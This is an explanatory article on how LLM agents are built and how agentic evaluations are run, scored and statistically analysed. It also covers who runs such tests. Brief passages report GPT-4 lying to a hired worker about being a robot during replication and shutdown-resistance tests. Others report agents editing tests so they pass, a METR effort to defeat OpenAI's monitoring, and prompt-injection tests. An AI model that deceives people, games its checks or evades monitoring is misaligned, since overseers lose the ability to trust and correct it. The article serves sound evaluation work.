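# LLM agents as an evaluation setting: how AI systems are tested on long tasks such as hacking and AI research

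## What an LLM agent is made of

An agentic evaluation is a test in which a large language model (LLM) receives a goal, a computer and a set of tools, works over many steps, and is scored on what it achieves. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups use these tests to estimate how well AI systems handle long tasks, such as breaking into a computer network or running a machine-learning experiment. The system being tested is an LLM agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses actions, tools carry them out, and the results go back to the model. The score depends on both the model and the software around it, so it is hard to interpret without knowing roughly what that software does.

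### How text becomes action

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It can't open a file or run a program. An agent can do these things because the model is connected to software called a scaffold, or harness, which supplies prompts, tools and memory and contains the control logic. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and describes an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model.

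*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a simple example of the loop, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The scaffold assembles a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and, last, the user's request, then sends it to the model. The reply contains either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". If there is a tool call, the scaffold runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call, which can happen after hundreds of calls.

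A tool call is also just text. Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* illustrates this with the Qwen3 models, which are trained to write each call between two special markers. When the closing marker appears, the scaffold interrupts the model, reads the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool, inserts the result between another pair of markers, and lets the model continue writing. Only the text given to the model and the state of the computer it works on change from step to step, while the model's parameters stay fixed.

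### Thoughts between actions

This loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which starts from a standard description of an agent. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) contains all observations and actions so far. *ReAct* enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", doesn't change the outside world or bring back an observation, but it joins the context and so affects everything the model writes afterwards. The model might use a thought to split a goal into subgoals, pick the useful line out of a long observation, or record that a subgoal is finished.

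Yao and colleagues tested the idea mainly by prompting PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a few worked examples in the new format. On ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of 134 unseen games. With the thoughts deleted from the same examples, the best prompt solved 45%. Depending on the examples chosen, ReAct prompts solved between 48% and 71%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, adding thoughts raised the score by less than two points, and reasoning without a search tool did slightly better than ReAct (29.4% against 27.4%). Yao and colleagues also noted a recurring failure in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and never got out of the loop.

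*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation of these gains. In its experiments, performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not on interleaving thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. Even trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, disrupted the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting trick, but a weaker one to ReAct as a way to organise an agent's loop, because current agents don't depend on a handful of examples to learn the format.

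All eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues read still use some variation of the loop. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined thirteen open-source coding agents and found that seven use a sequential ReAct loop as their main control structure. Eleven of the thirteen combine more than one pattern, such as writing, testing and repairing code in a cycle, planning and then executing the plan, making repeated attempts, or searching a tree of alternatives.

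### The parts one by one

**Tools.** The shell is the most general tool, since it accepts any command a person could type into a terminal, including commands that run code the model has just written. Many scaffolds add narrower tools for reading part of a file, replacing a passage, searching the web or fetching a page. With browser and computer-use tools, the model receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes. Rombaut found that the number of tools the model can call ranges from zero (in Aider, where the user does the navigating) to 37, but every agent that leaves the model to work by itself lets it read, search, edit and execute. A scaffold can also block a call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that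 it couldn't proceed.

**Planning.** In its simplest form, planning is reasoning text that the model writes before it acts. Codex also has a planning tool, which takes a plan and an explanation as input, and Claude Code has tools that create and update tasks on a list (for some models, only if the developer switches them on). These plans are notes that the model may depart from. Some products also have a stricter plan mode. In Mistral Vibe, the French company Mistral's coding agent, the model can write only to the plan file until it leaves that mode, so the software enforces the order of work.

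**Reflection.** An agent reflects when it checks its own work, retries, or records what went wrong. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a procedure with separate roles. An Actor, which can itself be a ReAct agent, attempts the task. An Evaluator scores the attempt. A Self-Reflection model reads the attempt and the score, then writes a short note on which action was the mistake and what to do instead. The scaffold stores the note and resets the environment, and the Actor starts again with the note in its prompt. The scaffold keeps only the last one to three notes so that the prompt fits within the model's context limit.

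On ALFWorld, a simple rule triggered reflection when the agent had got the same response to the same action more than three times in a row or had taken more than 30 actions. With reflection, the agent completed 130 of the 134 games over twelve consecutive trials, while an agent that retried without notes stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. On HotpotQA, giving the agent a written note raised its score by eight percentage points more than showing it its previous attempt. These figures measure success after repeated attempts, so they can't be compared directly with a score for a single attempt. The feedback between attempts on HotpotQA also came from a comparison with the correct answer, which isn't available in ordinary use.

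Reasoning models now do much of this themselves. They are trained to write a long, usually hidden, chain of reasoning before they answer, and Wolfe credits them with making it possible to break down long problems and recover from mistakes. They produce ReAct's thoughts without worked examples, and the scaffold only has to pass those thoughts along, as Codex does when it puts the model's reasoning back into the next prompt in encrypted form. They also do much of Reflexion's work within a single attempt, since the model can run the tests through an ordinary tool call, read the error and change course without a separate Evaluator. But a reasoning model can't learn unaided from an attempt that is no longer in its context, so Reflexion's notes across resets still need a scaffold to store them.

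Scaffolds have thinned out accordingly. Among the eleven systems in Barbaste and colleagues, only Aider still builds its main loop around reflection, feeding errors from code checks and tests back to the model up to three times by default. Hermes, from the company Nous Research, makes one check at the exit: if the model tries to finish after changing code without fresh evidence that the code works, the scaffold makes it continue. (Whether planning and reflection raise scores is a question for experiments that hold the model fixed.)

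**Memory.** Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (the word pieces it reads and writes) it can handle in one call. An agent's history grows with each command, and one verbose output can take up thousands of tokens. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the history with a summary once it passes a threshold. Other scaffolds delete the output of old tool calls, or have the model write notes to a file that it can consult later. Rombaut counted seven methods, and designers haven't settled on one.

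Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost when compaction summarizes it. It advises users to put lasting rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the scaffold supplies again with every request. In a long test, an agent that breaks a rule in its fortieth hour may no longer have that rule in its context. Claude Code also saves notes that carry over between sessions, so a tester who wants each attempt to be independent has to clear them.

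**Sub-agents.** A main agent can hand part of a job to another agent, called a sub-agent. In Claude Code, the sub-agent normally starts with a fresh conversation, works in its own context window, and returns only its final answer, which the main agent receives as the result of a tool call. This keeps the main agent's history short, but the main agent has to rely on a summary of work it hasn't seen, and anyone who reviews the run later also needs the sub-agents' transcripts.

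**Rules for stopping.** In a product, the loop ends when the model stops calling tools. In a test, it usually ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its budget of steps, time, money or tokens. Some scaffolds also check for the repetition that Yao and colleagues noticed. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, aborts after five identical tool calls, and OpenCode, an open-source one, asks the user what to do after three. Claude Code's developer kit labels a run a "success" when the model finishes without hitting a limit or an error. A run can get that label even if the model hasn't fixed the bug it was given, so an evaluation needs its own scoring rule.

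### A small scaffold and two large ones

An agent needs very little of this to get started. mini-SWE-agent is a research scaffold by the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub. Its core is a loop that queries the model, runs the shell command in the reply and appends the output to the conversation. The table draws mainly on the source-code study by Barbaste and colleagues. Its analysis of Claude Code is based on a snapshot that circulated in March 2026, so the current product may differ.

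| | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | core of about 100 lines | over 500,000 lines | about 1.1 million lines |
| Tools | the shell only | 43 | 25 to 30 |
| Long histories | keeps everything | summarises automatically | compacts automatically |
| Sub-agents | none | yes | yes |
| Isolation | containers such as Docker | optional sandbox | built-in sandbox for three operating systems |
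| Guard against getting stuck | caps on steps, time and malformed replies | none automatic | none |

The extra code improves benchmark scores less than one might expect. The developers' own figures from spring 2026 for SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, were at least 74% for mini-SWE-agent, 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex. These figures come from different models and dates, so they don't rank the three scaffolds, but they suggest that a hundred lines of code can be enough for this kind of task. Most of the code in the products handles permissions, user interfaces, extensions and recovery from errors. Mini-SWE-agent's developers say they put great effort into special tools and interfaces for their agent in 2024, and that a year later more capable models had made much of that work unnecessary.

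A small scaffold also makes comparison easier. SWE-bench runs a "Bash Only" leaderboard on which every model uses mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score come from the models. But a shared scaffold isn't quite neutral, because developers sometimes train a model further for its own scaffold. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, points to OpenAI's separate GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.3-Codex variants. A model trained with one set of tools may do worse with a bare shell than in the product people use.

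### A worked example

The following run is invented. The agent receives a small program that calculates library fines, along with this goal: "Some tests fail. Fix the program without editing the tests, then submit." It has a shell, a file editor, a task list, a sub-agent tool and a submit tool, and can make at most 20 tool calls.

| Step | What the model writes | What the scaffold returns | Element |
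|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A task list: run the tests, find the fault, fix it, run the tests again | The stored list | Planning |
| 2 | A command that runs the tests | Ten pass, two fail: a book returned on its due date counts as one day late, and a book three days late counts as four | Shell tool |
| 3 | A request to a sub-agent: find where the program counts late days | One sentence naming the file and the line | Sub-agent |
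| 4 | A thought: the formula adds one day too many. Then an edit that removes the extra day | Confirmation of the edit | Reasoning before acting; file tool |
| 5 | The test command again | Eleven pass, one fails: a book returned a day early now counts as minus one day late | Checking |
| 6 | A thought: the extra day was hiding a second fault, so the count must never fall below zero. Then a second edit | Confirmation of the edit | Reflection and retry |
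| 7 | A command that runs the tests and adds a line about early returns to a notes file | All twelve pass | Checking; memory |
| 8 | A call to the submit tool with a short account of the fix | The loop ends and scoring begins | Stopping rule |

At each step, the model's context contains the goal and all earlier steps except the sub-agent's own search. Reflexion used scaffolding outside the model to produce behavior like step 6. Here, an ordinary error message is enough because the model can reason about it.

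### What such a test measures

A question-and-answer benchmark gives a model one input and compares its output with a reference answer. In the example, there is no single output to compare. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, describe this as a shift from asking whether an output is correct to asking whether a system behaved correctly over time. Variation between runs is then part of the result, because an agent that succeeds once but fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average is good. The agent's surroundings also affect the result. A run may fail because of a vague task description or a broken tool, and then we learn nothing about the model from the failure.

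An agent's success rate also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any error makes the whole task fail. The agent will succeed about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). If it can notice and repair errors, as in step 6, this calculation no longer applies and the success rate can be much higher. Single questions are a poor test of this ability. An agent with a shell may also be able to change the files that decide its score, while a model answering a multiple-choice question has no way to edit the answer key.

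A model's ability is what it can do given a good scaffold, clear instructions and enough budget, while its propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options. In the library example, an agent may have the ability to repair the formula but a propensity to edit the failing tests until they pass, which the instructions forbid.

Measuring ability and measuring propensity call for different experiments. To measure ability, testers try to get the best performance they can. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure is harder to interpret, since a better prompt or a bigger budget might have changed the result. To measure propensity, testers can't push the model towards the behaviour they are looking for, because that would distort the result. They need conditions close to ordinary use and enough runs to estimate a rate, such as edited tests in three of a hundred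 runs. Deleting the words "without editing the tests" from the goal can change this rate without changing the model's ability to fix the program. The rate can also be zero for reasons unrelated to the model's propensity, such as when the agent never finds the test files or its scaffold makes them read-only.

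## How an agentic evaluation is run

Before an agent starts work, the testers make choices that affect its score. They choose the tasks, define success, and set how long the agent may work and how many attempts it gets. A December 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model is still a useful example because the testers recorded their procedure step by step, though newer models have long since surpassed o1's scores. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes (now called CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute), had access to the model for a limited period before its release.

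### From a risk to a set of tasks

The institutes were concerned that a model could help malicious actors carry out cyberattacks. That concern is too broad to test, so they focused on one ability, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically. The US institute took its tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges assembled by Stanford researchers. In such a challenge, the player has to find a secret string, the flag, hidden behind a security weakness. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed. Public tasks let other people repeat the test, but their solutions may be on the web or in the model's training data. Private tasks mostly avoid that problem, but outsiders can't inspect them.

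A task's goal, starting environment and scoring rule must be consistent. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a task description that leaves out the file path that the grader checks. An agent that does the work but saves it elsewhere will fail. To catch such problems, someone should solve each task in the agent's own sandbox, using only the information and tools the agent will get, and confirm that the scorer accepts the solution. It also helps to submit an empty answer and a lazy guess to confirm that the scorer rejects them. The US institute found and fixed bugs in some of the Cybench challenges before using them.

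A success rate also means little until we know how hard the tasks are for people. Cybench supplies the time that the first human team took to solve each challenge in the original competition, which ranges from under ten minutes to many hours. These times cost the testers nothing, but they are rough. Teams differed in size between competitions, and one of the competitions counted only its top eight teams. The UK institute had experts rate the difficulty of its challenges instead, with levels such as "technical non-expert" and "cybersecurity apprentice". The most direct method is to put people in the agent's place, with the same instructions and the same machine, and record how they do. (Turning such times into a time horizon is a separate step with its own problems.)

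### The parts of a test in Inspect

Much of this work is the same from one evaluation to the next, so testers share software for it. Inspect is an open-source framework that the UK institute develops with a company called Meridian Labs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide lists over 200 ready-made evaluations and explains how to write new ones. An evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer, and an agentic one adds tools and a sandbox. The guide's example is a small capture-the-flag test:

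| Part | General role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A list of samples, each with an input and a target | The challenge text and its files; the flag |
| Solver | Whatever produces the answer | A ReAct-style agent that can submit up to three times |
| Tools | The actions open to the model | A shell and Python |
| Sandbox | The isolated computer where commands run | A Docker container |
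| Limits | A stop for runaway attempts | 30 messages |
| Scorer | The rule that turns an answer into a score | A pass if the flag appears in the submitted answer |
| Log | The stored record of the run | Transcripts and results, open to inspection in a viewer |

The tester can change one part of the evaluation and keep the others. In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, the solver can be a single call to the model, the built-in agent, or a finished product such as Claude Code or Codex. Inspect's "Human Agent" lets a person attempt the task instead, so a team can collect human baselines under the same conditions as the agent.

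The three submissions in the example belong to a single run. When the agent's first answer is wrong, it learns this and continues with everything it has found so far. In a separate attempt, which Inspect calls an epoch, the agent starts over without any earlier findings. A score that allows three submissions therefore isn't comparable with a score from three separate attempts.

The model and Inspect both run outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends in the commands that the model requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* recommends this arrangement partly for security and partly because it lets testers swap environments easily. It divides isolation into three questions: which tools the model has, whether the model could break out into the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. A Docker container suits ordinary tasks, while the institute offers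 full virtual machines for high-risk ones. The institute has also helped CAISI, the independent evaluator METR and the research group Apollo Research adopt its sandboxing software.

Each sample gets its own sandbox, so one attempt can't leave files behind for another. Inspect copies in the sample's files, runs a setup script if there is one, and can connect several machines, such as an attacker's computer and a "victim" that holds the flag. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* guide, Inspect's automatically generated configuration cuts off the network, but a tester's own configuration replaces it completely. If the tester leaves out the line that disables networking, the container normally has outbound internet access, and the agent may be able to look up the solution. Even with that line, a web-search tool that runs outside the container still works, because the line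 only affects processes inside it.

### Practice runs, then the full run

Once the tasks were ready, the institutes first tested o1 on a development set, a group of practice tasks, and checked the results for faults that might be holding the model back. They adjusted prompts and environments and then ran the full set of tasks. Some faults remained, so they made further fixes on the development set and ran the full set again. Their version of o1 was prone to errors in tool calls and output format, so the staff gave the agent simple ways to recover.

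Practice tasks matter because a prompt tuned on the scored tasks will fit those tasks too well. The institutes kept the two sets of tasks mostly separate, although the staff had seen the results of the first full run before the second. The institutes also said that users with more time would probably find techniques the staff had missed.

In the US cyber tests, each attempt ended when the agent submitted the correct flag or had produced 100 messages, with one tool call per message. Every model attempted each of the 40 tasks ten times. A model's output is partly random, so attempts at the same task could go quite differently. All models had the same message limit, even though some cost more per message. The institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they warned that the results might understate what o1 could do with more resources.

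### How to score an attempt

A secret string, or flag, is the easiest result to check. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect's simplest scorer looks for the target anywhere in the output and ignores case by default. An agent is very unlikely to produce a long random flag by luck, but the check can fail badly when the target is short. An example in the *Sandboxing* guide asks whether a file exists and has the target "Yes", so an agent could pass by replying "Yes" without looking. Even with a long random flag, a pass shows only that the agent obtained the flag, not how. The scorer also gives no partial credit, so an agent that stops one command short gets zero, as does one that did nothing.

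For software tasks, the scorer can run hidden tests on the agent's program, as SWE-bench does. Hidden tests check how the program behaves, so they allow more varied solutions than a fixed answer does, but they miss any problem they don't test for, including most security flaws and unreadable code. They can also reject a correct program because it uses a different function name or error message from the one the test author expected.

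Many machine-learning tasks have a continuous score, such as a model's accuracy or a program's speed. To average over different tasks, testers usually convert each result s to (s − s₀)/(s₁ − s₀), where s₀ is the starting solution's score and s₁ is the reference solution's. The US institute reported an average normalised score for o1 on its machine-learning tasks. Normalised scores reflect small improvements that don't show up in a pass-or-fail result, but a high score on one task can offset failures on several others. For example, if the starting solution has 80% accuracy and the reference has 82%, an agent that reaches 86% scores 3.

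Programs can't check some kinds of work, such as a research plan or the way an agent handled a suspicious request. A person or a judge model usually grades this work from the transcript, using a rubric that lists what should pass and fail. Expert graders are slow and expensive, so El Filali and Bedar think they are most useful for calibrating cheaper methods. They also warn that a judge model's biases affect its scores. Testers can make this worse by accident, because in Inspect the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names another judge.

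*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with people in tests of fraud and information leaks, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges, and the tasks appeared in nine languages. If the user asked for something malicious, the agent passed only by refusing outright. If the user's request was harmless but a file contained a malicious instruction, the agent failed if it either obeyed the instruction or refused the harmless job. This prevents an agent from getting a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

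The exercise measured a judge's quality by its discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which the judge and the human annotator disagreed about pass or fail. There are two reasons to think this rate makes the judges look more accurate than they were. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their own. And when a judge reported a completed fraud where the annotator saw only a partial one, this counted as agreement because both verdicts are fails.

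A judge can also be useless despite a low discrepancy rate. If people pass 90 of 100 transcripts and the judge passes all 100, the rate is only 10%, yet the judge has missed every failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* page gives a better measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect. In this example it is about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance.

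Testers can use milestones to give partial credit, for example a quarter of the points each for finding a server, getting into it, reaching a second machine and copying a file. This separates a near miss from a complete failure and shows where agents get stuck. But milestones assume a particular route, so an agent that finds a shortcut to the file may lose points for the stages it skipped. An average score of 50% can also mean that the agent always completes the two easy stages and never gets further.

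Under any scoring rule, someone has to decide which attempts count. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* page gives the example of a run with one correct answer, one wrong answer, one crash of the scoring code and one verdict from a judge model that Inspect, the evaluation software, couldn't read. Inspect leaves out the last two attempts and reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the crash had happened while the agent was working, and the tester had chosen to score the unfinished work, a fail would have made the accuracy 1/3. A refusal that the scorer detects normally counts as zero. These defaults are sensible, but leaving out crashes raises the score if long and difficult attempts crash more often than easy ones.

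### Reading the transcripts

Because every scoring rule has gaps, testers also read transcripts of what the agents did. For example, cybersecurity experts from the US institute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency read o1's transcripts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and where the model was strong or weak.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for four faults that can't be detected from a score alone: the agent could see the answer, a tool was broken, the required answer format was unclear, or guessing was enough to pass. They also calculated how many transcripts must be read to rule out a high rate of such faults. If a fault affects 5% of transcripts and a human reader notices it 80% of the time, the chance that a transcript gets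 flagged is 4%, and the chance of finding nothing in 75 transcripts is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. So 75 transcripts with no flagged faults are fairly good evidence that the fault rate is below 5%. An automated reader that notices only half of the faults would need to check about 120.

The calculation assumes that the transcripts are independent and that we know how often a reader misses a fault. Neither assumption is entirely safe, because several attempts at one broken task tend to show the same fault, and most readers may not notice when an agent uses a leaked answer without saying so.

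### Repeated attempts at one task

Suppose an agent makes n = 10 attempts at a task and succeeds in c = 3 of them. The estimated chance of success in one attempt is 30%. Often, though, the user can check the result and try again, as an attacker can when an exploit either works or doesn't. Then the relevant quantity is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, usually called pass@k. The standard estimate is

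1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts in which every attempt failed. For k = 3 there are 120 groups of three, and 35 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%.

The counting formula is unbiased if the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, meaning that its estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions of the whole experiment. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives estimates that are too low on average. With the observed rate p = 0.3, it gives 66%. Microsoft's *Scoring Functions* documentation includes the simpler formula only for comparison.

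A different use calls for the opposite quantity, the chance that all k attempts succeed. This matters if a company wants to rely on an agent every day. Microsoft's example is an agent with an 80% success rate, which completes five attempts in a row only about 33% of the time. For our agent, counting groups as before gives these figures:

| Attempts k | At least one succeeds | Same, by the simple formula | All succeed |
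|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 71% | 66% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 92% | 83% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 97% | 0% |

The last row shows that an unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With k = n, the estimate for a task is 100% if the agent ever succeeded and 0% otherwise. The US institute's pass@10 for o1 was this kind of estimate, because o1 made exactly ten attempts at each task.

Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty about the 30%. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples because it stays between 0 and 1 and remains reliable near the ends. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence and p = c/n, its limits are

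[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

which here gives about 11% to 60%. Carried over to three attempts, that is anything from 29% to 94%. More attempts narrow the interval slowly. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, it would still run from about 22% to 40%.

### From one task to many

Extra attempts at the same task help us measure how well the agent does on that task, but not how it would do on a different one, because each attempt has the same weakness to find, the same files and the same wording. If the agent happens to know the relevant trick, it will probably succeed repeatedly.

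This effect is large in the o1 results. The model solved 45% of the 40 Cybench tasks at least once in ten attempts, and 35% of its 400 attempts succeeded. Its roughly 140 successes therefore all came from 18 tasks, where it succeeded nearly four times out of five, and it never solved the other 22. The standard error of the 35% success rate is about 2.4 percentage points if we treat the attempts as independent, but at least 6 points if we treat the tasks as the units.

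The institutes calculated the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the scores across N tasks by √(N − 1). Inspect also works at the task level by default, combining the repeated attempts at each task before aggregating over tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* guide. The best reference model had a single-attempt success rate of 30%, five percentage points below o1's. With errors of this size, that gap is weak evidence of a real difference, although a task-by-task comparison would be more precise because both models attempted the same challenges.

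Tasks can also be related, and agents tend to pass or fail related tasks together, such as ten challenges that need the same decompiler or ten bugs from one codebase. A clustered standard error accounts for this correlation. The calculation sums the differences between the tasks' scores and the overall mean within each group of related tasks, then squares each group's sum. Adding these squares, taking the square root and dividing by the number of tasks gives the standard error. It is larger when the differences within a group have the same sign, because they don't cancel out. Inspect computes clustered errors if the tester specifies which tasks belong together. The method works poorly with only a few groups.

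A hierarchical model describes the structure more fully. In a simple version, the number of successes on task j follows a binomial distribution with its own success rate pⱼ, and

log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = μ + a_d + bⱼ.

Here μ is the agent's general level, a_d is the effect of the task's domain d (such as web security or cryptography), and bⱼ is the effect of the individual task. The model treats the domain effects as draws from one distribution and the task effects as draws from another, and estimates the spread of each from the data. If the agent fails a task in all three attempts but does well on similar tasks, its estimated success rate on that task is then somewhat above zero. The UK institute's HiBayES software fits models of this family. They make good use of uneven data and provide uncertainty estimates for new tasks as well as those already tested. But their results depend on the assumed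 distributions, and the spread between domains is hard to estimate from only three or four domains.

No such method covers everything that might change the result. The institutes pointed out that their error bars for o1 don't show how the scores would change with a different agent design. The error bars are also of little use for judging real attacks unless the 40 challenges are a fair sample of what an attacker has to do, and the contest organisers chose the challenges for other reasons.

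### Estimating very small probabilities

For dangerous abilities, the success rate that matters may be one in a thousand or less, which is impractical to measure directly. If an agent fails all of ten full attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 30%. Lowering that upper bound to about one in 2,700 would take roughly 10,000 failed attempts in a row. Both bounds hold with 97.5% probability, assuming that all success rates were equally likely before testing.

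In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a shortcut for estimating an agent's chance of completing a task. They divided the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in order, prepared the state of the computer at the start of each one, and ran the agent ten times from there. The chance of completing the whole task is the product p₁p₂…pₖ, where pᵢ is the chance of passing milestone i once the earlier ones are done. Physicists and statisticians call this method multilevel splitting, and it is much older than language models.

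For example, suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of two milestones. Out of 100 full attempts, about ten pass the first milestone and one passes both on average, with a 37% chance that none do. With 100 runs from the start of each milestone, we would expect about ten successes at each, and could multiply the two success rates to estimate the rate for the full task.

Phuong and colleagues used the method on tasks related to self-proliferation, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure. On the task "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed all ten unguided runs at each of the four milestones. From these forty failures per model, they calculated an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of a complete success. This took far fewer runs than 10,000 full attempts, and nearly all of the reduction comes from assuming that the chances of passing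 each milestone can be multiplied together.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which multiplying milestone success rates underestimates the chance of passing them all in a row. Suppose an agent succeeds at everything when some hidden condition holds and at nothing otherwise, and the condition holds in a fraction r of cases. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a success rate of r, giving a product of r², but the true chance of passing both in a row is r. With r = 1%, the estimate is too low by a factor of 100. Such a condition is plausible. For example, success might depend on whether the agent settles on a good plan at the start of a run, which it then keeps to.

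The prepared states are another weak point. A human-written starting point may be tidier than anything the agent would have produced, which makes the next milestone too easy, or it may contain code or notes that the agent finds harder to continue than its own. Most tasks also allow routes to success that the milestones leave out. For example, an agent may be able to fix three bugs in any order or skip a stage entirely. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Højmark and colleagues found in 2024 that milestone estimates can understate the success rate of full attempts, which is a worse error in a safety test than overstating it.

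A correct bound on an agent's chance of success in one attempt isn't enough to bound its chance over many, which also depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Let B be the total number of tries at individual milestones, and let p be the chance of passing a milestone on each try. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of completing k milestones is approximately Bpᵏ when that chance is small. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the chance is approximately (Bp)ᵏ/k!, which grows much faster with B.

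They then applied their method to the DeepMind record of four milestones with ten failures each, and calculated how many tries an agent could make while its risk of completing the task stays below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The largest success rate p, common to all four milestones, that is still compatible with forty failures satisfies (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, which gives about 8.8%. If the agent starts over after every failure, its risk over B tries is at most (B − 3)p⁴, which stays below 1% up to B = 169. A computer-assisted proof raises this limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10 tries. This lower limit probably fits many hacking tasks better, because an attacker who has broken into one machine usually still has access to it after failing to break into the next.

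## Who runs the tests, and with what access

The researchers who recorded those milestone failures worked for Google DeepMind, which also built the models. Outside testers have to ask the developer for anything that isn't public, such as an unreleased model or its training records. The developer's terms affect what those testers can find and publish.

### METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems can act on their own. It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. The team announced in September 2023 that it was leaving and took its current name that December, according to METR.

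Its best-known early work was on GPT-4. Before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, the team ran an early version in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in text and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this program, with a rented server and a little money, could earn more, copy itself and become harder to shut down. They gave the model parts of that job, such as setting up a language model on a new server or hiring people online for small tasks. In one trial, a hired worker asked if it was a robot, and GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The model wasn't able to replicate and sustain itself.

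This was weak evidence about the model that OpenAI released. According to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC still had to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the risk. Fine-tuning matters because extra training can bring out abilities that a prompt doesn't.

METR has no legal power over developers. It described its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, and the companies gave it some non-public access and free computing credits for that work. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million, which it plans to use to study autonomous abilities, automated AI research, companies' monitoring systems and AI incidents. That autumn, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, an account of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal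 monitoring, and reviews of two sections of an Anthropic risk report.

### The British and American institutes

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has over 100 technical staff and says it has priority access to leading models. It isn't a regulator, so it works with developers by agreement. The subjects it studies include hacking, persuasion, and safeguards against misuse.

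Some of its work doesn't require a developer's permission. In one recent study, it tested the hacking abilities of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, and told it to concentrate on foreign models and on demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological weapons. That September, CAISI published a comparison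 of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, including tests of how easily malicious instructions could hijack an agent.

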